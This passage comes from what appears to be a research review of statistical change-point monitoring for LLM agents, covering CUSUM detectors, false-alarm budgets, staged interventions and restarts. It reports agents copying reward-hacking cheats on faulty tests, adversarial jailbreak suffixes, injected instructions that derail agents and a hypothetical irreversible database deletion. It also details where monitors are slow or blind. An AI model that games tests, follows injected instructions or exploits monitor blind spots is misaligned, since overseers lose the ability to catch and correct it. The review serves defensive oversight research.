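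*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hand-written rules to detect loops, skipped stages and long periods in a single stage of a programming task. When a rule detects a problem, the agent receives standard advice or a suggestion from a stronger model. On average, this raised the share of software issues resolved by 9.9 percentage points. It also did better than asking the stronger model for advice every five steps. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, for example, the success rate on one benchmark was 34% with the rules, 29% with advice every five steps and 22% with no intervention.

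The rule for long periods in one stage is a limit on duration, which is the best rule for a deviation that is always visible. But an agent may have good reason to spend many steps searching the code. Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent continue and only add advice, though they block actions such as submitting an untested repair. An alarm that only adds advice does little damage if it is false, so the monitor can raise it before anyone knows whether the deviation will last.

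### Excursions in the labels

None of these studies labels excursions separately from persistent departures, so none reports what share of excursions set off an alarm. They treat a deviation that ends in quite different ways:

| Study | What the labels mark | How a deviation that ends is treated |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair* | The onset of an injected fault | As normal, if the episode is a healthy one |
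| Zhang and colleagues | The decisive error in a failed episode | Mostly removed from the data |
| Huang and colleagues | The final outcome | As part of a success or a failure |
| *E-valuator* | The final outcome | As part of a success or a failure |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the whole episode is safe | As safe, if the agent handles the risk |
| Advani | Whether the sequence contains inserted bad steps | As an anomaly |

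*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* labels every step before a boundary as on track and every later step as tending towards failure, so its labels cannot mark a return to being on track. At the opposite extreme, *Trajectory Guard* creates artificial anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into a normal sequence, which may then continue as before. Its benchmark therefore credits a detector for raising an alarm at what could be a passing change.

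Duan and colleagues labelled which errors agents corrected. They did not use these labels to test a change-point detector, though the labels are suitable for that. Running a CUSUM over those episodes would show how many corrected errors trigger an alarm and how many uncorrected errors it detects in time.

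## Tests on long dialogues and generated text

Many agent episodes end before a detector can gather enough evidence. Long conversations and generated texts provide more observations, which makes them an easier test of the same methods.

Şenol had language models track a changing state over 100 turns. In one setting, a user reports deliveries to several warehouses and keeps asking how many crates one of them now holds. A program computes the exact answer at every turn. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are all small or old by late 2026. Each went through 30 dialogues in two versions, one showing it the full conversation, including its own earlier answers, and the other showing it only the latest message and a correct summary of the state.

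| Model | Full conversation, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The collapse occurred even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain it. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full conversation and 82% to 86% with the summary. In other dialogues, the questions became hard at turn 34 and easy again at turn 67. Accuracy fell and then recovered with the summary, as in an excursion, but never recovered with the full conversation.

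The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier answers and supplies a correct state, so the comparison can't show which of these prevents the collapse. A second experiment, on short mathematics tasks, comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier answers. Leaving them out raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90%.

### Why the detectors gave no early warning

A monitor in real use doesn't have the right answers, so Şenol also computed scores that don't need them. Consistency measures how often repeated answers to the same question agree, and stability measures how similar their wording is. Coherence is high when successive steps of the reasoning don't contradict each other. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 61% to 8%, stability rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98, and coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency declined more, from 0.79 to 0.64, but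 mostly after accuracy had already fallen. These scores can miss a drop in accuracy because a model that miscounts the crates can give the same wrong number every time, with the same plausible reasoning.

Şenol ran five detectors (CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN) on 20-turn averages of these scores and of accuracy. Şenol set each threshold on the 12 dialogues per model whose difficulty never changed, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of them. With the full conversation, however, these dialogues collapsed too. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. On the other scores, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

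The collapse was large enough to detect. If a model's error rate rises from 40% to 90%, a CUSUM given both rates gains about 0.55 units of evidence per turn and needs about 13 turns to detect the change at an ARL of 1,000. But the decline began at turn 1 in every dialogue, so none contained a normal period to use as a baseline, and setting a threshold on these dialogues would count the collapse as normal. The baseline would have to come from conditions in which the model works properly, such as the summary version.

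With the summary, only the planned changes remained, but the detectors still did poorly. Şenol tuned two rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other models. A CUSUM on accuracy found 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A limit on coherence gave a signal in 11 of the 18 changing dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also in 6 of the 12 unchanging dialogues with Llama and 3 with Gemma.

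Some of these failures came from flaws in the study itself, which Şenol discloses. The ADWIN detector that never raised an alarm had an error in its formula, although correcting it changed none of the conclusions. The main monitor also waited for its 20-turn window to fill and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. Some of the changes came at turn 34.

A later version removed this delay by running a CUSUM on single turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. The CUSUM on accuracy found 13 to 15 of the 18 changes, depending on the model, but the threshold from GPT-4o-mini caused false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanging dialogues. The CUSUM on coherence found only 5 to 8 changes. Among dialogues with both alarms, the coherence alarm came first in 3 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 1 of 7 for Gemma and none of 2 for Llama.

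Şenol designed this version after seeing the first results, so it needs a fresh test. Consistency and stability were complete only for GPT-4o-mini, so how they behave in the other two models is unclear. Twelve unchanging dialogues are too few to confirm a 5% limit on false alarms, because a detector with a 22% false-alarm probability per dialogue would still raise no alarm in any of the 12 about one time in 20.

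### The smallest drop one dialogue can reveal

Şenol also derives how large a drop in accuracy must be for this kind of monitor to detect it. Suppose the monitor scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then averages the last W answers from each of m dialogues at the same turn, giving n = mW answers in total. Let accuracy fall from p0 to p1 = p0 − δ, and let σ0 = √(p0(1 − p0)) and σ1 = √(p1(1 − p1)). If the answers are independent, the average is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation σ0/√n before the drop and σ1/√n after it.

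A Gaussian quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm limit must therefore be at

p0 − 1.645σ0/√n.

For an 80% chance of detection, the new mean must be at least 0.84 of its own standard deviations below this limit. Combining the two conditions gives

δ ≥ (1.645σ0 + 0.84σ1) / √(mW).

With an accuracy of 0.8 and a 20-turn window, the limit for one dialogue is 0.65, and accuracy has to fall to 0.56, a drop of 0.24. The first column of figures below shows this drop and the values for pooled dialogues.

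| Dialogues pooled | One look | 67 looks | Detectors in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The second column allows for repeated checking. A monitor that checks every turn from 34 to 100 has 67 chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% equally among them raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 3.18. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 answers and tend to give false alarms together.

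Dependence between answers raises the bound further, and it is likely here because one mistake in the state can spoil several later answers. If neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further turn, the standard deviation of the average of 20 answers is about 1.7 times what it would be if the answers were independent. The smallest detectable drop for one dialogue is then about 0.40, even with a single look.

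The last column shows the drops that Şenol's detectors could find within 33 turns 80% of the time in simulation. The planned changes in the real dialogues lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so one dialogue was rarely enough to detect them. The bound applies only to detectors that set a limit on the window average, and CUSUM can use more than 20 turns. But even a CUSUM given the exact error rates would need about 47 turns to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.56 at an ARL of 1,000.

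### The onset of a hallucination

Within a single text, each token is an observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 2,700 generated texts, averaging about 120 tokens, in which people marked every invented statement. The labels fit the two-state model well. A faithful token has a 0.4% chance of being followed by an invented one, and an invented token has a 91% chance of being followed by another, so invented statements last about 11 tokens on average.

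For each token, the study computes 33 numbers, which include the generating model's own probabilities. If these numbers were independent from token to token, each invented token would supply about 3.5 units of evidence. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the limiting formula then gives a delay of log(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Onsets caught | Mean delay when caught (tokens) |
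|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 31% | 30.8 |
| Boosted decision trees | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 30% | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

The last of these is a learned CUSUM. A neural network estimates the log-odds that each token is invented, and the detector subtracts an allowance from each estimate and adds up the results. The allowance is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful tokens and the average for invented ones. The method does not require knowing the two distributions in advance.

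The actual delay is 11.5 tokens, compared with a theoretical delay of 1.3. Part of the gap arises because the network's log-odds provide only 0.78 units of evidence per token, which raises the theoretical delay to 5.9 tokens. The rest comes from the formula's assumption that scores are independent, when neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94. A version of the formula that allows for correlation predicts 126 tokens, so neither version predicts the actual delay accurately.

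Using a better score sped up detection more than accumulating scores across tokens did. The fastest detector in the table was 19.3 tokens faster than the slowest. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees accounted for 12.9 of those tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the trees accounted for 4.5. The remaining 1.9 tokens were within the noise.

The delays exclude the onsets each detector missed. If a miss counts as a delay to the end of the text, the mean delay is 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate is also high for texts of this length. With a constant 1% chance of a false alarm per token, about 70% of clean 120-token texts would have at least one. The true share is probably lower because correlation makes the alarms cluster. Limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would still require an ARL of roughly 12,000 tokens.

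For comparison, suppose an invented statement begins halfway through a 120-token text. An alarm that ignores the text and has a 1% chance of sounding at each token would first sound after the onset 25% of the time, with a mean delay of about 27 tokens. Much of the linear classifier's result may therefore be due to chance. The learned CUSUM is clearly faster than this random alarm, but it caught no more onsets than the random alarm would in this example.

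Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is often too long to catch an invented statement in progress, because only about a third of them last more than 11 tokens. Most are excursions in the statistical sense, since the text becomes faithful again without intervention. But the false claim stays in the text, so a detector shouldn't ignore excursions in this case.

### Adversarial prompts

Some attackers add a computer-optimised string to a harmful request to make a model comply. The added text can read fluently, which defeats filters that look for improbable wording. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) instead monitor entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. They take the baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user's message, and run a CUSUM over the tokens of the message.

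They tested this on six models, using 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to be about as improbable overall as the attacks. The CUSUM had an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best limit on a window's average improbability. The two methods were almost equal on one model. Accumulation helped much more here than in the hallucination study. With Llama 2 7B, replacing a limit on single tokens with a CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 for token improbability. One likely reason is that the added text forms a continuous stretch of the prompt, so its small deviations can add up.

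The CUSUM raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking prompts automatically. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, it caught about 84% of attacks but also flagged 18% to 29% of ordinary prompts, depending on how unusual those prompts were. If 4% of prompts were attacks, at most about one alarm in six would be genuine. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report the detection delay in tokens, though none of the alarms in their main test on this model came before the added text began. They don't claim the method is optimal, because entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend on each other.

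Their CUSUM also uses an allowance of zero, so the sum wanders even on text that matches the baseline. It is therefore more likely to reach the threshold on a long harmless prompt than on a short one.

A CUSUM has fewer observations to add up when each one is a turn of a conversation. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks that spread a harmful request over a dialogue of about five turns. A trained model rates the risk at each turn, and a CUSUM adds up the ratings. Adding the CUSUM to the system reduced false alarms from 13.8% to 7.9% of harmless dialogues, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 94% to 89%. The average warning before the attacked model complied was already short, and it fell by about a quarter, from 1.49 turns to 1.11.

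### False alarms over a thousand tokens

In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) show how easily a guarantee can fail on a token stream. They monitored a small model, in ordinary and compressed forms, as it solved 100 school mathematics problems. They first examined a score that adds the entropy to the log-probability of the chosen token. Entropy is the average negative log-probability, so this score averages zero however bad the text is. When the model repeats itself with near certainty, both terms are close to zero and the monitor accumulates almost nothing.

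The replacement score combines jumps in entropy with a direct measure of repetition. The detector bets that this score will exceed a baseline and resets its winnings as CUSUM does. With a guessed baseline of 0.15, it raised alarms on 93% to 95% of texts, because the average score in good texts was already 0.23. Raising the baseline to 0.41, so that 90% of tokens in good texts scored below it, reduced the false-alarm rate to about 20%. The detector then caught 46% of failed texts from the compressed model and 56% of those from the ordinary one.

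The detector exceeded its nominal limit of 5% for two reasons. First, as with the violation flag, the expected score given the past must not exceed the baseline, but this score depends on recent tokens, so a good text can contain long stretches where it does. Second, each reset gives the detector another chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees the 5% limit for a single bet that never restarts, but a CUSUM over 1,000 tokens needs a threshold of 20,000 under the general bound of m/A. Ettifouri and colleagues also note that they still need to separate the texts used for calibration from those used for evaluation, so even the 20% may be optimistic.

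### Recognizing when reasoning has settled

Change-point methods can also detect a desirable change, such as a reasoning model settling on an answer. These models write out their working before they answer, and they often continue after they have found the answer. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) interrupt the model every 128 tokens, prompt it for its current answer and measure the entropy of that answer. The entropy is high while the model explores and usually falls sharply once it settles. A CUSUM detects the fall and stops the reasoning.

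This is the closest of these tests to the problem of separating excursions from lasting changes. In 63% of the reasoning records they classified, the entropy dropped and then rose again at least once before the model finally settled. Stopping at the first drop would often mean taking an unfinished answer. On these records, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
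| No early stopping | 55.6% | 11,027 |
| Stop at one confident answer (DEER) | 41.0% | 9,120 |
| Stop when answers repeat (Dynasor) | 46.9% | 9,029 |
| CUSUM | 54.1% | 9,375 |

CUSUM saved almost as many tokens as the other two methods and lost far less accuracy. The exact figures need some caution, because they imply a much higher overall accuracy than the 41% that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model and test. But the comparison between the methods agrees with their main results. Across three models and three tests, CUSUM used about 10% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. Both alternatives were less accurate.

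CUSUM tolerates the temporary drops because Xu and colleagues set its threshold very high. If successive measurements were independent, a threshold of 6.9 would be enough for an ARL of 1,000 measurements. They used thresholds of 35 to 125, which they chose on 100 sample problems. The theoretical delays are long as a result:

| Model | Evidence per measurement | Threshold | Delay in measurements | Delay in tokens | Tokens saved |
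|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 35 | 40 | 5,100 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 65 | 64 | 8,200 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.31 | 125 | 95 | 12,200 | 6% |

Part of the delay is deliberate, since answers keep improving for about 20 measurements after the entropy first falls. The rest comes from waiting for temporary drops to pass, which is practical only with a very long record.

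A false alarm here means that CUSUM stops a record too soon. In one test, stopping early led to a wrong answer in 4.3% of the settled records that would have ended correctly. CUSUM also stopped records in which the model had settled on a wrong answer, because the entropy of the answer shows only that the model has settled on one.

### Tokens and agent steps

Token streams suit these methods better mainly because they are longer. At an ARL of 1,000, the limiting formula gives a delay of 14 observations for a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Making false alarms 100 times rarer raises the delay to 23 observations, about 2% of a 1,000-token text. The multi-agent episodes in AFTraj-2K last 11.5 turns on average, and an episode of that length would end before either delay was over.

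Long streams also make calibration easier. The hallucination study has 2,700 texts containing about 341,000 tokens, and 1,757 of the texts have no invented statements, whereas Şenol had 12 unchanging dialogues per model.

Counting tokens exaggerates this advantage, however, because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information. In the hallucination study, scores are so correlated that about 22 tokens carry as much information as one independent observation, so a 120-token text contains only five or six. More tokens also mean more chances of a false alarm, so limiting false alarms per text requires a much longer ARL than applying the same limit to a short episode.

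An agent also writes tokens, often hundreds in a single step, so a supervisor could run a token detector inside each step. This could catch repetition before the step ends. It would probably miss the coding agent's wrong edits to the date code, which could be fluent and confident throughout.

Reading 500 tokens per step can show sooner that the agent has strayed. It would do little to shorten the wait for evidence that the deviation will last, because that wait depends on how many steps agents usually take to recover.

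## Running detectors over many agents and acting on alarms

A false-alarm rate that suits one agent can overwhelm someone who supervises thousands. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 200 steps a day, or two million steps in total. If every agent has a detector with an ARL of 10,000 steps, the detectors raise about 200 false alarms a day.

How much this matters depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, so the agents finish 20,000 a day, and the detectors catch 70% of persistent departures. The last column below adds alarms from excursions, assuming that 10% of episodes contain an excursion and 20% of those episodes set off the detector.

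| Episodes with a persistent departure | True alarms per day | Chance false alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Share after adding 400 excursion alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 140 | 200 | 41% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 200 | 7% | 2% |

At the lower rate, a reviewer would read about 44 alarms to find one real departure. Even without excursions, the ARL would have to be about 1.3 million steps for nine in ten alarms to be real. By the limiting formula, detecting a lasting shift of one standard deviation would then take about 28 steps instead of 18, so more episodes would end before the detector caught the departure.

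### Choosing between ARL and false-alarm probability

If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step, the two measures convert as follows for 100-step episodes:

| ARL (steps) | False-alarm probability per episode | Episodes with a false alarm per day, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,903 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 199 |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

For short episodes, it is better to control the probability of a false alarm in each episode than the ARL, because the detector restarts with each episode and a long ARL can hide frequent early alarms. The probability is also easier to measure, because the supervisor only has to count the normal episodes that set off an alarm. But even if 300 normal episodes produce no false alarm, the supervisor can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it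 is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal episodes without a false alarm.

For an agent that works for months, the ARL is more useful than a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. That limit is stricter, and Saha and Ramdas point out a drawback for detectors that must learn the baseline. The behaviour after a change might be another agent's normal behaviour, on which the detector must usually raise no alarm, however long it runs. The detector therefore has some chance of never reporting the change, which makes its mean delay infinite.

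### Limiting the share of false alarms

Giving every agent the same ARL limits the number of false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, suggest that the share of alarms that are false may matter more in practice. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged streams that haven't changed. If a supervisor investigates 20 flagged agents and two haven't changed, the share is 10%.

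No detector with a finite average run length (ARL) can keep the false discovery rate (FDR) low in every case. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) give a simple proof in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. Suppose no agent ever departs from its normal behaviour and the supervisor waits for the first alarm. An alarm eventually comes, and it is false, so the FDR at that moment is 100%, however long the wait. They therefore allow the error to grow with the time spent monitoring, and call the ratio of error to time "error over patience". If this ratio is at most α and monitoring lasts at most H steps, the FDR is at most αH, whenever the supervisor decides to act.

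Their main method runs an e-detector on each of K agents. It finds the largest number r for which r agents have values of at least

K / (αr),

and flags those agents. The proof takes only a few lines. Each false flag adds 1/r to the share of false flags, and 1/r is at most α/K times that agent's value. The share is therefore at most α/K times the total value of all the agents that haven't changed. Each of those values averages at most H, so the expected share is at most αH.

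For 10,000 agents, 100 steps and an FDR of 10%, α is 0.001 and the threshold is ten million divided by r. If only one agent has departed, by one standard deviation, its detector takes roughly 32 steps to reach the threshold. If 100 agents have departed by that much, the threshold for each falls to 100,000 and the delay to about 23 steps. An e-detector run separately on each agent with a threshold of 1,000 would need only 14 steps, but it would not limit false alarms across the group.

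Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 steps, with lasting shifts of half a standard deviation:

| Method | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Steps to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to flag 80% of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Threshold K/(αr) | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Fixed threshold K/α | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

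*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) introduces SHEREF, a method that lets streams join and leave, as agents do when their episodes start and end. However, it limits the false discovery rate (FDR) only at times fixed in advance. That limit doesn't cover a supervisor who acts on the first alarm, because the time of that alarm depends on the data. An older method that limits the FDR to 5% at each fixed time still raised a false alarm in 91% of the simulations without a change.

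The proof doesn't require agents to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid given the records of all the others. An outage on a shared server would break this condition, because a normal agent may have a 5% chance of a failed command overall but a much higher chance when commands from other agents on that server have just failed.

The guarantee also counts any changed stream as a correct discovery, so it doesn't limit alarms caused by temporary changes. It applies to the agents flagged at one moment, not to all the agents a supervisor has stopped during the day.

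A Bayesian detector allows a simpler rule, which is to flag every stream whose probability of a change exceeds 90%. Halme and Koivunen report that this keeps the FDR below 10% on average if the assumed frequency of changes is right. Applying the same threshold to the probability of the "departed" state in the three-state model should also count alarms on excursions as errors, though this relies on correct assumptions about how long excursions last.

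### When to pool agents

Pooling means running one detector on the combined scores of many agents. It is most useful when a single cause affects them all, such as an update to their shared model. Suppose an update raises every agent's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. At an ARL of 10,000, a detector on one agent would need about 1,840 steps to detect the shift. The average score of 100 independent agents varies a tenth as much as one agent's score, so the same shift is one standard deviation of the average and takes about 18 steps to detect. Pooling dialogues has the same benefit in Şenol's bound on detectable drops in accuracy.

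Suppose one agent's score rises by two standard deviations while the other 99 stay normal. A detector on that agent alone takes about five steps to detect the change, while a detector on the pooled average takes about 460, by which time the bad episode is over.

Pooling also helps less when the agents' scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, detecting the update takes about 200 steps instead of 18, and a threshold set for independent agents would raise far too many false alarms.

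Some methods combine agents without averaging away the exceptions. Halme and Koivunen describe one by Xie and Siegmund that adds up

log(1 − p + p × e^ℓ)

over all agents, where ℓ is an agent's evidence since a common starting step and p is the assumed share of agents affected. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as only 0.16, while evidence of 10 counts as 7.7. Weak evidence from many normal agents therefore adds little noise. In simulations with 100 streams, methods of this kind were fastest when the change affected one stream, and a method that estimates all the shifts together gained ground as more streams changed.

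Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled detectors usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that must identify which streams changed. A supervisor can run both, using the pooled detector to notice a bad update and separate detectors to find individual agents whose behaviour has changed.

The pooled score also needs a stable population. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) argues that a team's shared understanding can change while each agent still appears healthy. Kopteva tracked the average embedding of up to 750 posts at a time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Several apparent patterns failed control tests. Nobody controlled which agents were posting, so the average could change without any agent changing.

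### Departures that spread

Agents that read each other's work can also change their behaviour together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. The share that broke the rule was 4% when the shared record contained only honest work, and 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

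Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depends on the model. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

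An alarm for one agent is therefore evidence about its neighbours. An increase in the chance of cheating from 2% to 44% raises the log-odds by about 3.7, which is as much evidence as a detector gains from about seven steps of a lasting one-standard-deviation shift. A supervisor could lower the alarm thresholds for agents that have read the flagged agent's work. Grouping related alarms would also help, because 50 alarms from one team may be a single incident. Comparing each agent with its current teammates would be a mistake, since the baseline would move as the cheating spread.

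Catching the original cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better: with them, cheating in the networks was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Starting afresh may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, 39% cheated.

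### Setting the threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on the cost of a needless interruption, F, and the cost of each step of delay, D. Let m be the length of an episode, ρ the share of episodes with a departure, I the evidence per step after the change and A the ARL. The expected cost per episode is then roughly

F × m/A + ρ × D × log(A)/I,

which is lowest when

A = F × m × I / (ρ × D).

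Suppose an interruption is as bad as 20 steps of delay, episodes last 100 steps, one in 100 contains a departure and the shift is one standard deviation. The best ARL is then 100,000 steps, with a delay of about 23 steps. If an interruption is only as bad as one step of delay, the best ARL falls to 5,000 steps and the delay to 17. Making interruptions 20 times worse relative to delay adds only six steps of delay, so a rough estimate of the relative harm is good enough.

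This calculation assumes that the episode lasts long enough to be detected and that every step of delay does equal damage. Damage may instead grow as an agent builds on its own mistake. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Poor for the case where each step of delay does β times as much damage as the one before. The optimal detector is then a CUSUM that adds an extra log β to its sum at each step. With β = 1.1, the extra amount is 0.095 per step, and a 20-step delay does 57 times as much damage as a one-step delay.

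The formula also leaves out passing changes in behaviour. A supervisor can include them by running the detector on recorded episodes at several thresholds, counting an interruption as needless whenever the agent recovered, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total loss.

### Staged responses

A sensitive detector can trigger a closer check instead of stopping the agent, and a slower detector can stop it if the deviation continues. Suppose the company lowers the ARL to 1,000 and has a judge model examine each alarm. Chance alone would then cause about 2,000 alarms a day, and if the judge wrongly confirmed 5% of them, about 100 agents would be interrupted needlessly. That is half as many as with a single detector at an ARL of 10,000, and the first alarm for a shift of one standard deviation comes about five steps sooner. The judge also examines only a few thousand records a day instead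 of two million steps. However, it will wrongly dismiss some real departures.

For the coding agent, the CUSUM alarm at step 17 could trigger the check and some advice. The clock described earlier could then stop the agent at step 29, unless the return detector has cancelled the clock.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system for agents that answer questions by searching. After each step, a supervising model gives a one-word judgement on whether to intervene, and it reasons at length only if the answer is likely to be yes. In training, it learned how much an intervention at each point changed the final result. That effect is closer to what a supervisor needs to know than whether the score has changed.

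| System | Frequency of intervention | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | About once per task | +1.84 points | +6.66 points |
| Five agents | About a quarter of turns | −1.04 | +3.90 |
| Five agents | Every handoff | −7.14 | +5.34 |

Needless interventions can do harm. When the untrained supervisor intervened at every handoff, it increased the agents' turns per task from 9 to 24 and made their answers worse. But with one agent, the trained supervisor raised the average F1 score over seven sets of questions by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible. Some of this gain may have come from the supervisor's ability, because it was a stronger model than the agent it supervised.

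LivePlan, the rule-based monitor of Liu and colleagues, is also staged, because it calls its advisor model only when a rule detects a problem. The share of software issues resolved rose by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points with LivePlan, at an average extra cost of $0.08 per issue. Some of the gain may have come from ordinary variation between attempts. On the harder benchmark, the gains were 5.5 to 15.2 points over all issues, but 3.4 to 9.9 points on those where two unmonitored attempts had the same result.

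Liu and colleagues also counted how often each method spoiled a success. These are the totals for three agents on the harder benchmark:

| Method | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |
| Advice every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| Rules with standard messages | 68 | 44 |
| New plan and complete restart (SAGE) | 63 | 60 |

Regular advice rescued slightly more episodes than LivePlan but spoiled four times as many. LivePlan is still very sensitive, and its advisor stepped in during 83% to 94% of episodes on this benchmark. One rule raises an alarm after seven steps in the same phase, because the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful episodes and 7.61 in failed ones. These averages are so close that many successful episodes probably trigger this alarm too, and they would be cut short if the alarm stopped the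 agent.

### Where to restart

If advice fails, the supervisor can send the agent back to an earlier step. Dubey's repairs and Lee's more modest restart estimate suggest this can be worthwhile, but the supervisor has to choose the step. For the coding agent, the onset estimated from CUSUM's last reset is step 11.

The same scores show how uncertain this estimate is. Suppose the change is equally likely to have begun at any step from 8 to 17. The probability of each starting step is then proportional to e raised to the evidence since that step:

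| Step at which the change began | Probability |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 30% |
| 11 | 33% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 13 to 17 | 16% |

Returning to the state before step 11 would have only a 70% chance of removing the mistake. Returning to the state before step 8 would almost certainly remove it, but would also discard three more steps of work. The earlier checkpoint is better unless those steps took a lot of time or money.

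The backward search of El Hamraoui and colleagues can refine the onset estimate from an outside detector such as CUSUM. It starts at the estimated onset and examines only that step and earlier ones, so it would miss anything the agent changed between then and the alarm, and it is safer to start reading at the alarm.

Whether returning an agent to an earlier step will work depends on what it did while off course and what caused the error. If the agent only read information and the cause was a chance error, returning it to an earlier step is enough. If the cause is still there, such as an email containing a malicious instruction, the agent also needs a warning or it will repeat the mistake. If the agent changed anything, the method sends the case to a person.

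El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the two read-only cases on 40 tasks, inserting instructions to make the agents drift. A small trained model diagnosed the drift and chose where to restart. Without recovery, the agents completed none of the tasks.

| Agent | Cause of drift | Completion without drift | Completion after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Temporary | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | Still present | 42.5% | 35.0% |
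| GPT-4o mini | Still present | 20.0% | 7.5% |

Recovery worked well when GPT-4o handled it, with a completion rate of 45.0%, slightly higher than without any drift. But GPT-4o mini often did not act on the warning. The figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

### Checks before irreversible actions

Going back to an earlier step can't undo every action. If the coding agent had deleted a customer database at step 14, the CUSUM alarm would have come three steps too late, and the test of persistence 15 steps too late. A lower threshold doesn't solve this, because the harmful action may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

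Irreversible actions therefore need a check before the agent carries them out. LivePlan shows that this is practical, since it takes only a few milliseconds to apply its rules to each proposed action. However, after five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the agent proceed so that it doesn't get stuck. That is acceptable for an untested repair, but a deletion should wait until someone approves it.

These checks need their own false-alarm budget. If one step in 50 is irreversible, the company's agents need 40,000 checks a day, and a check that wrongly holds 1% of normal actions would hold 400 a day. Each hold delays one action and leaves the rest of the episode intact, so the company may be able to tolerate more false holds than false stops.

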